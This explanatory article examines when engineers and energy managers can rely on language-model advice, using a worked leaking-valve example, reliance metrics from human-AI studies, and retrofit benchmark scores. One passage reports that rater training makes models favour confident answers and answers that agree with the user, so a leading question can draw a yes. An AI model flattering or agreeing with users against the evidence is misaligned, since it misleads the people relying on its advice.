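# When to trust and when to check a language model's technical advice in building and energy management

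## Technical advice from a language model: the setting and an example

A large language model (LLM), such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, is a computer program that writes text in reply to text. Engineers, facility managers and energy managers now ask these models technical questions, such as why a piece of equipment is malfunctioning, which retrofit to choose or how to set a control. The reply arrives in seconds and reads well. The person who asked must then decide whether to act on it immediately or check it first. Checking means testing the reply against evidence other than the model's own statements, such as a measurement, a manual or a calculation.

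Such decisions can affect a good deal of energy use. Heating, ventilation and air conditioning (HVAC) account for roughly 38% of the energy buildings use worldwide, according to *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems*, a research review by Neubauer, Hong and colleagues (2026). Neubauer and colleagues also warn that LLM tools for building management have spread faster than sound guidance on where to use them.

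### Who asks, and for what

Operators monitor a building's plant daily and respond to its alarms. They ask what an alarm means, what to check first, or where the manual describes the procedure. Maintenance technicians, who repair the equipment on site, want the same information in more detail, including the steps in order, the safety precautions, and the unit's history from old work orders.

Energy managers answer for consumption and cost. They ask what caused last month's peak in demand, how to read a tariff, which retrofit to choose and what setpoint (the target value that a controller tries to hold) is right. Energy modellers build computer simulations of buildings, and they ask for files. EnergyPlus, a widely used simulation program, takes a long structured text as input, which a language model can write or repair. *Context-aware LLM-based AI Agents for Human-centered Energy Management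 Systems in Smart Buildings* (He and Jazizadeh, 2025) adds the occupant who finds a room stuffy and wants the system to fix it. The paper's prototype serves homes, where the person asking often knows less about the equipment than an operator would.

Some mistakes in these answers are noticed much sooner than others. Someone who opens the manual will see that a page was misquoted. A simulation file with a syntax error will not run, but one with the wrong floor area will run and give believable figures, which Neubauer and colleagues call "executable but wrong". People may never notice a bad diagnosis or setpoint, because the building keeps working.

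### Why a fluent answer can be false

Developers train a language model on a large body of text until it predicts well which word, or piece of a word, comes next. They then train it further on people's ratings of its answers. Neither stage gives the model information about a particular valve in a particular basement. When someone asks about that valve, the model composes its reply from patterns in text about other valves, and the reply reads equally well whether or not those patterns fit the case.

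Researchers call a plausible falsehood of this kind a hallucination. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace it to ordinary statistics and to the way developers grade their models. When nothing in its training separates true statements from false ones, a model will produce some false ones. Most tests also give "I do not know" no more credit than a wrong answer, so training a model to do well on them trains it to guess. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns none, a guess with one chance in ten of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I do not know" earns zero.

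The ratings have the same effect. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that raters often prefer a confident answer to a hedged one, and *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) reports that they also prefer answers that agree with them. So an energy manager who asks "should I raise the setpoint?" may have made a yes more likely. Researchers have not settled how far developers can fix these problems. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites a mathematical proof that no language model can be free of hallucination on every input, but also evidence that larger models have usable internal signals of their own uncertainty.

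Two methods can give a model some of the information that training cannot. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a collection of documents or data for passages relevant to the question and gives them to the model before it answers. For a question about a chiller, the model might receive pages from that chiller's manual. In tool use, the model writes a request, such as a database query, a short program or a simulation run, and other software carries it out and returns the result for the model to use. Both methods can tie an answer to the building in question and leave a record that a person can check. Neubauer and colleagues note that they also introduce new errors, because the search can miss the relevant page, the model can call the wrong tool, or an early mistake can carry through later steps. Answers based on an outdated manual will also be outdated.

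### What the building records

Most of the operating data that such tools can fetch come from the building management system (BMS), which records sensor readings and controls heating, cooling, ventilation and other plant. Meas, Machlev and colleagues (2022) write in *Explainability and Transparency of Classifiers for Air-Handling Unit Faults* that almost every large commercial building has a BMS, with thousands of data points. *A dataset for fault detection and diagnosis of an air handling unit* (Ahern, O'Sullivan and Bruton, 2023) contains the records of one air-handling unit, the machine that conditions air and blows it through ducts to the rooms, at an industrial site in Ireland. Its twenty data points are air temperatures at successive places along the unit, room temperatures, fan power, and the control signals to dampers and valves, all recorded every 15 minutes.

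A control signal of 0% records the command to close a valve, but the valve itself may still be open. In the Irish data, the signal for the hot-water valve is tagged "HWVlvPos", which a newcomer or a language model could easily mistake for the valve's measured position.

Fault detection and diagnosis (FDD) means using operating data to find out whether equipment is malfunctioning, and why. Engineers have built FDD tools without language models, using fixed rules, physical models and statistics. *Building fault detection data to aid diagnostic algorithm creation and performance testing* describes commercial products that continuously run a large library of detection rules against the BMS data while staff deal with the results on a screen. A typical rule tests an equation and lists the causes that could make it true. A language model can work from the same data, but it can also settle on one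 cause and write a persuasive paragraph for it.

So far this is all advice, meaning text that a person reads and may or may not follow. With a suitable connection, a model can also send commands to the BMS to change a setpoint or move a valve, which is direct control. He and Jazizadeh's design both answers questions and operates household devices. Intermediate arrangements differ in who reviews what. When a model only gives advice, an error reaches the plant only if a person relies on the advice by acting on it. An operator who enters every suggested setpoint into the BMS without reading it loses that protection, even though the model has no direct control.

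### Why the outcome is a poor judge

Experience is a poor way to sort good advice from bad in buildings, partly because the records are poor. Buildings are often decades old, have been retrofitted several times and are thinly documented, and sensor names vary between manufacturers. At the Irish site, each log file was named with arbitrary letters and numbers, and Ahern and colleagues needed the facilities team to work out which sensor it belonged to. Some data were missing and some timestamps were wrong. The researchers learned only from meetings that staff had fixed the outside-air damper fully open as a precaution during the COVID-19 pandemic, and that the site had later replaced both coil valves. Without that knowledge, someone reading the logs could well diagnose a stuck damper. No one knows which faults the unit actually had over the period, so no one can confidently judge whether a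 diagnosis of it is right.

Sensors also fail. *Development of FDD-ON* (2026) distinguishes bias (a constant error), drift (a growing error) and freeze (a reading that stays the same while the true value changes). BetterBricks' *Common Opportunities* (2017), a guide for building operators, lists sensor error among the five main sources of operating waste, along with simultaneous heating and cooling.

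The control system can also hide faults, because it compensates for them just as it does for weather. *Re-tuning Commercial Buildings Resources*, guidance from the US national laboratory PNNL, gives the example of an economizer, a set of dampers that lets in cool outdoor air to reduce the need for mechanical cooling. When the economizer's control goes wrong, mechanical cooling makes up the difference and the air still leaves at the right temperature, so the fault can go unnoticed.

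The remaining evidence is the energy bill, which arrives late and also reflects everything else that affected energy use. Suppose a manager changes a setpoint at the end of September and the cooling load falls in October. October was also cooler, and a tenant may have moved out. To work out how much the change saved, the manager needs to estimate what October's energy use would have been without it. When the true saving is a few percent, the error in that estimate may well be larger than the saving.

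### The leaking valve

The following example is invented, but its details are ordinary. An air-handling unit draws in a mixture of outdoor air and air returning from the rooms. The mixture passes a heating coil fed with hot water, then a cooling coil fed with chilled water, then a fan. A valve on each coil regulates the water flow, and the controller adjusts both valves to hold the supply air (the air sent to the rooms) at a setpoint of 13 °C. An energy manager notices that the unit is heating and cooling at the same time. It draws heat from the boiler on a mild day while its cooling valve is well open.

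The manager describes this to a language model and asks what to do. The model recommends raising the supply-air setpoint from 13 to 16 °C, on the grounds that the unit cools the air more than the rooms need. This advice would be reasonable for some buildings. *Public Art Gallery AHU Trend Analysis* (Ellis, 2012) describes a museum unit that delivers air at a constant 55 °F (about 13 °C) to additional heating coils near the galleries. In such a system, warmer supply air can reduce both cooling and reheating.

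The true cause here is a leaking heating valve. The controller has signalled the valve to close, but hot water still seeps through the heating coil. The cooling coil removes the unwanted heat, so the rooms stay comfortable. The calculation below assumes constant airflow, 1 °C of warming from the fan and plausible values for the other temperatures.

| Temperatures in °C | As found | After the advice | After repairing the valve instead |
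|---|---|---|---|
| Air entering the coils | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Air after the heating coil | 24 | 24 | 20 |
| Air after the cooling coil | 12 | 15 | 12 |
| Supply air, after the fan | 13 | 16 | 13 |
| Heating by the leak | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Cooling by the cooling coil | 12 | 9 | 8 |

Following the advice reduces the cooling from 12 degrees to 9. The bill falls a little and the manager can report a success, but the leak still adds 4 degrees of heat that the cooling coil has to remove. Repairing the leak would save 4 degrees of heating and 4 degrees of cooling without changing the setpoint.

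In a unit with a variable-speed fan, even the small saving shrinks. If the rooms are at 23 °C, supply air at 13 °C is 10 degrees cooler than the rooms, but air at 16 °C is only 7 degrees cooler, so the fan has to move over 40% more air to remove the same heat. ASHRAE, the American society of heating and air-conditioning engineers, publishes a collection of standard control sequences called Guideline 36. An addendum to it (ASHRAE, 2021) lists too high a supply-air setpoint among the possible causes when duct pressure stays low with the fan at full speed.

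The new setpoint also makes the fault harder to find. On a cooler day, when air enters the coils at 11 °C, the leak and the fan together warm it to exactly 16 °C, the new setpoint. Both valve signals read 0%, and the graph shows no sign of a fault. Under the old setpoint, the cooling valve would have been open then, and someone might have noticed that this was odd.

Ellis found a real leak of this kind in another unit at the same museum, which served an art storage vault. The vault held a steady 70 °F (21 °C). The heating valve was shut except when the unit was drying the air, and the chilled-water valve was 30 to 40% open. Yet the air warmed from about 65 to 70 °F as it passed through the unit, more than the fan alone could have warmed it. Nobody at the museum knew of a problem, and repairing the heating valve saved over $4,000 a year.

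A check exists, and it is cheap. An operator commands the heating valve shut from the BMS, waits for the coil to lose its remaining heat, and compares the air temperatures before and after the coil. With a tight valve they agree to within the error of the sensors. ASHRAE gives the test a standard form, "Temperature rise across inactive heating coil", which reports a fault when

T_after − T_before ≥ √(ε_before² + ε_after²)

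Each ε is the expected error of one sensor, and the rule adds an allowance for fan heat if the fan is between the two sensors. If both sensors have an expected error of 1 °C, the threshold is 1.4 °C. Often the only reading in front of the coil is the mixed-air temperature. ASHRAE assumes an error of 3 °C for that reading because the air there is unevenly mixed, which raises the threshold to 3.2 °C. The 4-degree leak in the example exceeds both thresholds, but a 2-degree leak would be detectable only with the better sensors.

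Some units have no sensor directly after the heating coil. BetterBricks' *AHU preheat/heating coil and cooling coil* (2017) suggests placing a portable temperature logger there. A rise in temperature does not quite prove a leak, since a faulty sensor could produce the same readings. A technician should also check for a temperature difference between the pipes into and out of the coil, using a thermometer or, cautiously, a hand.

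If the air does not warm, the valve is not leaking and something else is causing the heating. The unit may be drying the air on purpose, by cooling it and then reheating it, or someone may have overridden a setpoint. The control loop may also be badly tuned. The trade magazine Engineered Systems describes a museum unit whose cooling valve repeatedly opened too fast, overshot and triggered the heating again, while conditions in the galleries stayed steady.

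## What calibrated reliance means and how it is measured

Reliance means acting on advice. An energy manager who raises the supply-air setpoint because a language model recommended it has relied on the model, and the change is visible in the BMS log. Many researchers use the definition of trust from *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of how people use automatic systems. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person has something to lose.

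People can rely on advice without trusting its source. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a customer who does not trust a bank adviser but still decides that the advice is the best option. The customer could also trust the adviser in general but reject one recommendation. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) adds that people rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload. An operator with forty open alarms may do so for the same reasons.

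Trust questionnaires predict behaviour only loosely. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a general study of AI advice, compared participants' scores on a trust scale with how often they followed the AI. The correlation was about 0.43, so the scores accounted for 18% of the variation in following. Schemmer and colleagues asked people recruited online to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine. When the AI explained its advice, participants whose first answer was wrong accepted correct advice 39% of the time, compared with 30% without explanations, yet average trust stayed at about 4.4 on a seven-point scale. Facility managers' survey reports that they trust a tool are therefore weak evidence of how they use it.

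Compliance means doing what an instruction requires. If a manager orders a technician to enter every setpoint the model proposes, the log will show perfect agreement with the model, but the technician is complying with the manager and may think the advice is poor. Researchers have often blurred the distinctions between such terms. Schemmer and colleagues note that earlier studies of trust, compliance, acceptance and utilisation mostly aimed to get people to follow as much AI advice as possible.

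In statistics, "calibrated" has a separate meaning and describes stated probabilities. A model is calibrated in this sense if about 80% of the diagnoses it gives an 80% probability are right. A manager can ignore well-calibrated probabilities, or rely sensibly on a model that never states any, having learned that it reads tariffs well and wiring diagrams badly. Calibrated probabilities also may not help a manager decide which answers to check. If a model is right 70% of the time and attaches "70%" to every answer, its probabilities are perfectly calibrated but don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

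### Trust matched to capability

Hardly anyone fully understands a large building's management system, let alone a language model. Lee and See argue that trust guides reliance where complexity and unforeseen situations make full understanding impractical. Trust guides reliance well only if it matches what the system can do. Over-trust exceeds the system's capability, and distrust falls short of it. In *The more you know* (2019), a study of automated driving, Kraus and colleagues describe calibrated trust as an exact match between trust and capability, which shows in the absence of misuse and disuse.

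The terms "misuse" and "disuse" come from a 1997 paper by Parasuraman and Riley. Misuse means relying on automation inappropriately, typically because the user hasn't noticed that an assumption behind it has failed. An operator misuses a fault-detection program by accepting its results after a contractor has swapped two sensors. Disuse means rejecting automation that would have helped, as when an operator mutes the program after three false alarms in its first week and never opens it again. For advice, misuse corresponds to over-reliance (following wrong advice) and disuse to under-reliance (rejecting right advice). Lee and See caution that reliance is often a matter of degree. An operator might accept a diagnosis, doubt the stated cause and make half of the recommended change.

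Calibrated reliance, also called appropriate reliance, means following advice when it is right and setting it aside when it is wrong, as far as the available evidence allows. This has to be judged case by case, so matching trust to a model's average capability is not enough. A manager may correctly expect a model to be right on 70% of questions and still have to decide whether to follow its advice about a particular valve.

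Automation bias is the tendency to let an automated aid replace one's own attention and judgement. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* describes it as deferring to a system's output even when contrary evidence is available. It can lead to errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, such as raising a setpoint when the actual problem is a leaking valve. It can also lead to errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the aid did not flag it. For example, a model's summary of the night's alarms might leave out the one unit that was heating and cooling simultaneously at 3 a.m., and an operator who reads only the summary would have no reason to check that unit. Most experiments on AI advice cannot detect these omissions because they provide advice in every case.

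### First answer, advice, final answer

To find out whether advice changed someone's mind, a researcher has to know what the person thought before. The usual design, called a "judge-advisor system", comes from research on human advisers. The participant first answers alone, then sees the advice, and then gives a final answer. Without the first answer, agreement is ambiguous, because an operator who answers "leaking valve" after seeing that answer from the model may have known it already.

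When the answers are numbers, researchers can calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

Suppose an energy manager estimates that new fan drives would cut a building's electricity use by 10%. A language model's estimate is 20%, and the manager revises the first estimate to 14%. The weight of advice is (14 − 10) / (20 − 10) = 0.4. A weight of 0 means the advice had no effect, and a weight of 1 means it replaced the manager's own estimate. The weight is negative if the manager moves away from the advice and exceeds 1 if the manager moves past it. It is undefined if the advice equals the manager's first estimate.

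This ratio measures influence only. If the true saving is 20%, the manager's error fell from 10 points to 6, and moving further would have been better. If the true saving is 8%, the error grew from 2 points to 6. Statistics does offer a target. For two estimates that are right on average and whose errors are independent, the best weight on the advice is

w = σ²_person / (σ²_person + σ²_advice)

where each σ is the typical size of that party's error. If the manager is typically off by 3 points and the model by 6, the best weight is 9/45 = 0.2, and the manager's 0.4 was too much. In practice few managers know either figure. The errors may not be independent either, since the model has probably learned from the same rules of thumb as the manager.

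Weight of advice also fails for choices with no midpoint, such as whether to repair a valve or raise a setpoint. For these, researchers often report the agreement fraction (how often the final answer matches the advice) or the switch fraction (how often people change their first answer after seeing the advice). In their review of such measures, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out that neither fraction accounts for whether the advice was right.

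### Two ratios and a hundred valves

Schemmer and colleagues propose a pair of ratios that do take account of it:

relative AI reliance = (cases with a wrong first answer and right advice that end right) / (all cases with a wrong first answer and right advice)

relative self-reliance = (cases with a right first answer and wrong advice that end right) / (all cases with a right first answer and wrong advice)

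They leave out cases where the person and the AI agree from the start, because nobody can then tell whose judgement the final answer rests on.

In this example, an operator judges whether the heating valve leaks in each of 100 air-handling units. A language model reads the same data and gives its own yes or no, and the operator then gives a final answer. Afterwards a technician tests every valve. The table shows invented results. Its "simple count" column uses the most common definition, which always counts following wrong advice as over-reliance and rejecting right advice as under-reliance.

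| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Units | Simple count | Two ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | 30 | Appropriate | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 10 | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 8 | Appropriate | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 12 | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | 30 | Appropriate | Left out |
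| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 10 | Over-reliance | Left out |

Relative AI reliance is 30/40 = 0.75 and relative self-reliance is 8/20 = 0.40. The operator alone would have been right about 50 units, the model was right about 70, and the operator with the model's help was right about 68. Always picking the better of the two answers would have given 90 correct, because both answers were wrong for the other ten units.

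The model clearly helped, since the operator got 18 more units right with it than without it. But accepting every answer unread would have scored 70. Compared with blind acceptance, the operator's own judgement corrected 8 units and introduced errors in 10. For this set of cases, the final score is 30 + 40 × (relative AI reliance) + 20 × (relative self-reliance). With relative AI reliance at 0.75, the operator would have had to reject at least 11 of the 20 pieces of wrong advice to do better than blind acceptance, but rejected only 8.

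Blind acceptance does well here because the model was right in two thirds of the disagreements. If the model had been right in 20 of them and the operator in 40, blind acceptance would score 50 and the unaided operator 70. Nobody knows in advance which of these results a building will produce, and an operator who no longer forms an answer before seeing the model's will struggle to notice when the model gets worse.

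The same operator looks better under the simple count when the model is right, because the operator ended up agreeing with 60 of its 70 right answers, or 86%. In half of those 60 cases the operator already had the right answer. On wrong advice the operator looks worse, with 22 cases of over-reliance out of 30, but ten of those are mistakes the operator would have made anyway. Schemmer and colleagues think this distinction also matters ethically, because being talked out of a right answer differs from being unable to find it.

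A person can maximise relative AI reliance at the expense of relative self-reliance, or the reverse, so a study that reports only one of these ratios is incomplete. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found such a trade-off. Explanations that used examples produced higher relative AI reliance than explanations based on features of the case, but lower relative self-reliance than no explanation.

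Neither ratio includes the ten shared errors. In a real building these may be the most troublesome, because when the operator and the model agree, nobody has a reason to look again. Since both answers are wrong, choosing between them more skilfully will not correct the error, but testing the valve will.

### Sound judgement and bad luck

Both ratios grade a decision by how it turned out. Fok and Weld (*In Search of Verifiability*, 2023) call this outcome-graded reliance and object that nobody can apply it until the result is known. It can also grade identical decisions differently. They describe two loan applications with the same details and the same AI recommendation, where one borrower repays and the other defaults. The equivalent in a building would be two units with identical trend graphs, where the model diagnoses a leaking valve in both. One valve does leak, but the other unit has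 a faulty temperature sensor. An operator who follows the advice both times gets one success and one case of over-reliance for the same decision.

Fok and Weld prefer strategy-graded reliance, under which following advice is appropriate when the adviser can be expected to do better than the person. Suppose a person is right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure and follows the AI, and the AI turns out to be wrong, the person had bad luck but made no mistake of judgement. The same holds at less extreme odds, as long as the advice was probably right given everything the person could have known.

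A person can also have a good outcome-graded record and still get weak results. In another of their examples, an AI is right only 10% of the time, but two people can always tell when it is right. They follow it in those cases and otherwise work alone, one with 80% accuracy and the other with 50%. Both have near-perfect outcome-graded reliance, yet one gets 82% of answers right and the other 55%.

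If an operator's expectation rests only on the overall track record, the best policy is always to follow whichever is usually better, the operator or the model, and together they can never do better than that one alone. They can do better if the operator also knows something about the particular case. For example, the operator may know that the model does badly on units whose sensors someone has renamed, or that it seldom reports a leak in a sound valve, so "leak" is safe to accept and "no leak" deserves a second look.

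Knowledge of a model's errors is useful only if the errors have a pattern. Schemmer and colleagues explain that nobody can pick out random errors, so judging case by case would gain nothing if all errors were random. A model that mistakes the "HWVlvPos" command for a measured position will probably do so on every unit with that tag, and an operator who knows this can catch the error each time.

Their hotel-review experiment shows how outcome grading can penalise a sensible person. The AI was right on 86% of reviews overall, but the researchers chose each participant's 16 reviews so that it was wrong on half of them, and did not tell participants how accurate it was. A participant who had learned the 86% figure and reasonably followed the advice every time would have scored zero on relative self-reliance.

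Strategy grading also has a weakness that is serious in buildings. It requires an estimate of how often the model and the operator are right on similar questions, but as the leaking valve example showed, operators seldom find out who was right. Fok and Weld accept that people with poor estimates may follow the strategy and still do badly. The strategy compares only how likely the model and the person are to be right. Advice with a 90% chance of being right may still be worth checking if the check takes ten minutes and an error would be expensive. Outcome measures are still useful over many cases, where luck tends to average out. They are least reliable for judging one decision or a set of cases chosen to contain many errors.

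### Following too often, or on the wrong occasions

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) starts from a contradiction that also appears in the example of the hundred valves. The operator scored 68 with the model's help and the model alone scored 70, which suggests that the operator should have followed the model more. But where the two initially disagreed, 12 of the operator's errors came from following wrong advice and 10 from rejecting right advice, which suggests that the operator should have followed it less.

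To resolve this, Guo and colleagues separate how often a person follows advice from how well the person picks the occasions. They define the reliance level as the probability of following the advice when it differs from the person's own answer:

γ = Pr(final answer = advice | advice ≠ first answer)

The operator followed the model in 42 (30 + 12) of the 60 disagreements, so the reliance level γ was 0.70. Under this measure, the appropriate level is that of an ideal decision-maker who has the same case data, first answer and advice, reasons correctly about the probabilities, and picks one of the two answers. If the data were good enough to separate right from wrong advice in every case, the ideal decision-maker would follow the model in 40 of the 60 disagreements, a level of 0.67, and would judge 90 units correctly.

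The method then asks how well the ideal decision-maker would do if forced to follow the advice as often as the real operator did. With 42 acceptances to make, the ideal decision-maker would accept the 40 right answers and two wrong ones, and score 88. The gap between 90 and 88 is what the operator lost by following slightly too often. The gap between 88 and the actual 68 is what the operator lost by following on the wrong occasions. Guo and colleagues divide both gaps by the most that combining the two parties could add to the better one alone, here 90 − 70 = 20:

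reliance loss = (90 − 88) / 20 = 0.10

discrimination loss = (88 − 68) / 20 = 1.00

Helping this operator see which diagnoses are doubtful could gain up to twenty units, compared with at most two from telling the operator to trust the model less.

Twenty is too high if the data cannot separate the cases that well. Suppose the only useful clue is whether a unit has a temperature sensor directly after the heating coil. Of the 60 disagreements, 36 concern units with the sensor, and the model is right in 32 of them. It is right in only 8 of the other 24. The ideal decision-maker therefore follows the model in the 36 cases and the operator in the 24, and scores 32 + 16 + 30 = 78.

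| Units right, out of 100 | Data separate every case | Only the sensor is informative |
|---|---|---|
| Better of operator alone and model alone | 70 | 70 |
| Ideal decision-maker | 90 | 78 |
| Ideal decision-maker, following as often as the operator did | 88 | 76 |
| Operator with the model's help | 68 | 68 |
| Lost by following too often | 2 | 2 |
| Lost by following on the wrong occasions | 20 | 8 |

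Real case data are too varied for anyone to know the true ceiling. Guo and colleagues therefore calculate an upper bound by treating each case as unique and a lower bound by grouping similar cases.

Guo and colleagues applied the method to three published experiments, none of them about buildings. In one, online participants answered questions from a law-school admission test with an AI's help. The original researchers suspected that explanations had failed to improve results because they made people over-rely on the AI. Guo and colleagues found that participants followed the AI somewhat too often, but that this reduced their performance very little. Nearly all the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. In a second experiment, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much more accurate than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from their answers.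 An experiment like that can show almost no improvement from combining people and AI.

People can score higher on appropriate reliance without getting better at telling right advice from wrong. If most advice in a test is right, they can raise their scores by following more advice indiscriminately. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised participants' appropriate-reliance scores by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons, with no evidence that participants got better at judging which advice was right.

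Guo and colleagues measure reliance in payoffs, which need not be counts of right answers, so a missed leak that wastes thousands of dollars a year can weigh more than an unnecessary visit by a technician. The researcher must know the correct answers, the first answers and the costs, which few building owners could supply for even a dozen decisions.

### What the studies have measured so far

Researchers have not agreed on one measure. Raees and Papangelis searched for experiments, published from 2018 on, that measured appropriate reliance through people's behaviour, and 22 of the 729 records they found qualified. Ten used the simple count, ten used the two ratios, and two used a scheme that classifies the technology's influence as beneficial or detrimental. The same event can be classified differently under each. If the person and the AI are both wrong at first but the person's final answer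 is right, the case is appropriate reliance under the simple count, is left out of the two ratios, and is "beneficial under-reliance" under the third scheme. Two studies that both report that a method "improved appropriate reliance" may therefore not have measured the same improvement.

More studies directly measured over-reliance (13) than under-reliance (8). Participants were novices in 20 of the 22 studies, about 45% of the studies used tasks unrelated to participants' expertise, and 7 used a simulated AI. The results mostly describe how members of the public treat advice on one-off tasks, often for small payments. The studies are a reasonable source of methods and hypotheses for building management, but their results cannot predict the rate of over-reliance among chief engineers.

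### Why a technical conversation is hard to score

All these measures work best when a question has one right answer and the person either accepts or rejects the advice. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that conversations with language models rarely take this form. The few language model studies they cite used this format by asking participants to judge whether factual statements were true or false.

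Managers often have no first answer to record, which is why they ask the model. A researcher can require one, but that changes the behaviour under study, since a person who has committed to a diagnosis may read the reply differently. Managers can also reveal their opinion in the question, and the model may partly repeat it in the reply. A judge-advisor experiment treats the first answer and the advice as separate contributions, so it would count this repetition as independent support.

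The conversation may run to ten or more turns. Suppose the model mentions the setpoint in its first reply, the manager fetches setpoint data, and the discussion never returns to the heating valve. Even if the manager writes the final plan without copying anything from the model, that first reply would have determined which data anyone looked at. Neither the switch fraction nor the weight of advice would measure that influence.

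Replies are also often partly right. In the leaking-valve example, the model correctly said that a higher setpoint would reduce cooling but was wrong about why the unit was wasting energy. A manager might accept the point about cooling, doubt the cause and send a technician to test the valve. Whether that manager relied on the advice depends on which part of the reply we consider. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest scoring the parts of a reply separately and tracking how much of it people adopt from turn to turn.

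They also propose that, where no answer key exists, relying on a model counts as appropriate if the person achieves the desired result. This test might work for code that either runs or crashes, but it would often mislead in buildings. The manager who raised the setpoint would count as having relied appropriately because the bill fell, even though hot water was still leaking through the coil.

These scores also don't show whether people check the advice. An operator who tests the valve before accepting a correct diagnosis gets the same score as one who accepts it unread, because the first answer, the advice and the final answer are the same in both cases. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend recording whether people check, for example by logging which sources they open, and treating frequent acceptance with little checking as a warning sign even when the scores are good. They also suggest controlled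 studies with planted errors. For building work, a researcher could hold a heating valve slightly open on a test unit, or simulate the fault, and then watch which of the model's claims an operator acts on and which the operator tests first. The researcher would know the correct diagnosis from the start, but the study would cover only the faults the researcher had thought to plant.

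## How accurate the advice is on building and energy tasks

To rely on a model sensibly, an operator needs some idea of how often it is right on similar questions. Scores in published tests run from under 10% to nearly 100%, depending on the task, the model and what the researchers counted as a right answer. The tests below measure how good the models' own answers are, but not what people would do with them.

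### Choosing a retrofit

Shu and Zhao (2025), in *Can AI Make Energy Retrofit Decisions?*, tested seven models released between September 2024 and February 2025: ChatGPT o1 and o3, DeepSeek R1, Grok 3, Gemini 2.0, Llama 3.2 and Claude 3.7. They asked each model about 400 simulated US homes from ResStock, a dataset that a US national laboratory built to represent the country's housing. The prompt described each home with 28 facts that most households would know, such as the county, the floor area and the thermostat settings, and listed 16 retrofit packages with their costs. Fifteen included a heat pump, some with insulation, air sealing and electric appliances, and the other had only insulation and air sealing.

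The models had to name the package that would cut carbon dioxide emissions most and the one with the shortest payback period, meaning its cost divided by the yearly saving on energy bills. Shu and Zhao built the answer key from EnergyPlus simulations of every package in every home and from unit prices in a second database. They merged packages that differed only in heat pump efficiency and ranked the remaining ten options for each home.

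A "top-5" score in this test means that the model's single choice was among the five best options in the simulation. The last column of the table gives the score for picking one of the ten options at random.

| Rank of the model's choice | Carbon: average | Carbon: range across models | Payback: average | Payback: range across models | Blind pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 38.8% | 25.5–54.5% | 11.1% | 6.5–14.3% | 10% |
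| Among the best three | 69.6% | 53.8–86.3% | 26.1% | 15.0–44.0% | 30% |
| Among the best five | 79.0% | 68.5–92.8% | 32.6% | 19.5–52.5% | 50% |

The rise from 38.8% to 79.0% comes entirely from relaxing the standard, and it applies only to carbon. On payback, the average model did no better than random choice by the strict standard and clearly worse by the loosest one. Scores that far below chance suggest a consistent mistake, and Shu and Zhao found one in the models' reasoning. Most models chose the package with the lowest price without accounting for its savings. A $1,200 measure that saves $60 a year takes 20 years to pay back, twice as long as a $6,000 measure that saves $600 a year. When the researchers added a reminder to consider both the investment and the savings, the models' explanations covered both, but their recommendations often stayed the same.

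Carbon is an easier goal than payback because only one quantity matters. A package that replaces the heating, seals the house and electrifies the appliances will probably rank near the top in most homes, so even a model that simply favors the biggest package will come close. Payback depends on the ratio of cost to saving, and a modest error in either can reorder the list. The answer key's payback rankings can be wrong for the same reason, since a contractor's quote may differ a good deal from a database price.

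Gemini 2.0 found the best option for carbon more often than any other model but the best option for payback least often, so a model's accuracy on one goal is not a reliable guide to its accuracy on the other. Asking a second model is also a weak check. The seven models chose the same package slightly less often than chance would predict, so a second opinion will often just add another candidate. Models that agree can also both be wrong. ChatGPT o1 and Grok 3 were right and wrong about payback on the same homes, and only 19.5% of each model's choices were among the best five.

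Only ChatGPT o3 and DeepSeek R1 showed detailed working. Both estimated the home's current energy use, subtracted a percentage for insulation, divided by the efficiency of the new heating system, added assumed savings from appliances and compared the totals. An engineer might well make a rough estimate the same way. But the two models assumed different starting figures, and on carbon o3 had the highest top-5 score of the seven models while R1 had the lowest.

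### A model trained on simulated homes

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of one task. In *Catalyzing Informed Residential Energy Retrofit Decisions via Domain-Specific LLM*, Shu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small model that anyone can download, on about 536,000 simulated US homes. Each example paired a plain description of a home with the three best of nine measures, such as wall insulation, solar panels or new lighting, and their estimated costs and savings. The researchers then tested the model on homes left out of the training.

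In this test, the model named three measures, and the researchers counted the answer as correct if the best measure was among them. Choosing three of the nine at random would score 33%. The base model scored 79.3% on carbon and 49.8% on payback, while the fine-tuned model scored 98.9% and 93.3%. These scores aren't comparable with those from the 2025 test, where a model got credit for only one choice and the options were different.

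The gain on payback is large, but it shows that the model learned to reproduce a simulator's rankings. The test homes came from the same simulated stock as the training homes and used the same price formulas, so the score doesn't measure how well those rankings match savings in real houses. The task may also be easier than it looks, because lighting and solar panels together filled about two thirds of the top-three places for payback. A fixed list that contained both might score quite well on every home. Shu and colleagues also scored only the replies their software could read, and the fine-tuned model produced fewer readable replies than the base model, mainly because of formatting errors.

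When the researchers randomly removed up to 40% of the less important facts about each home, the fine-tuned model's payback score hardly changed, but the base model's score rose from 49.8% to 64.8%. They suggest that fewer details made the choice simpler. If so, a manager using a general-purpose model may get better advice by giving it only the facts that matter than by pasting in every known fact about a building.

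### Questions about a home's own data

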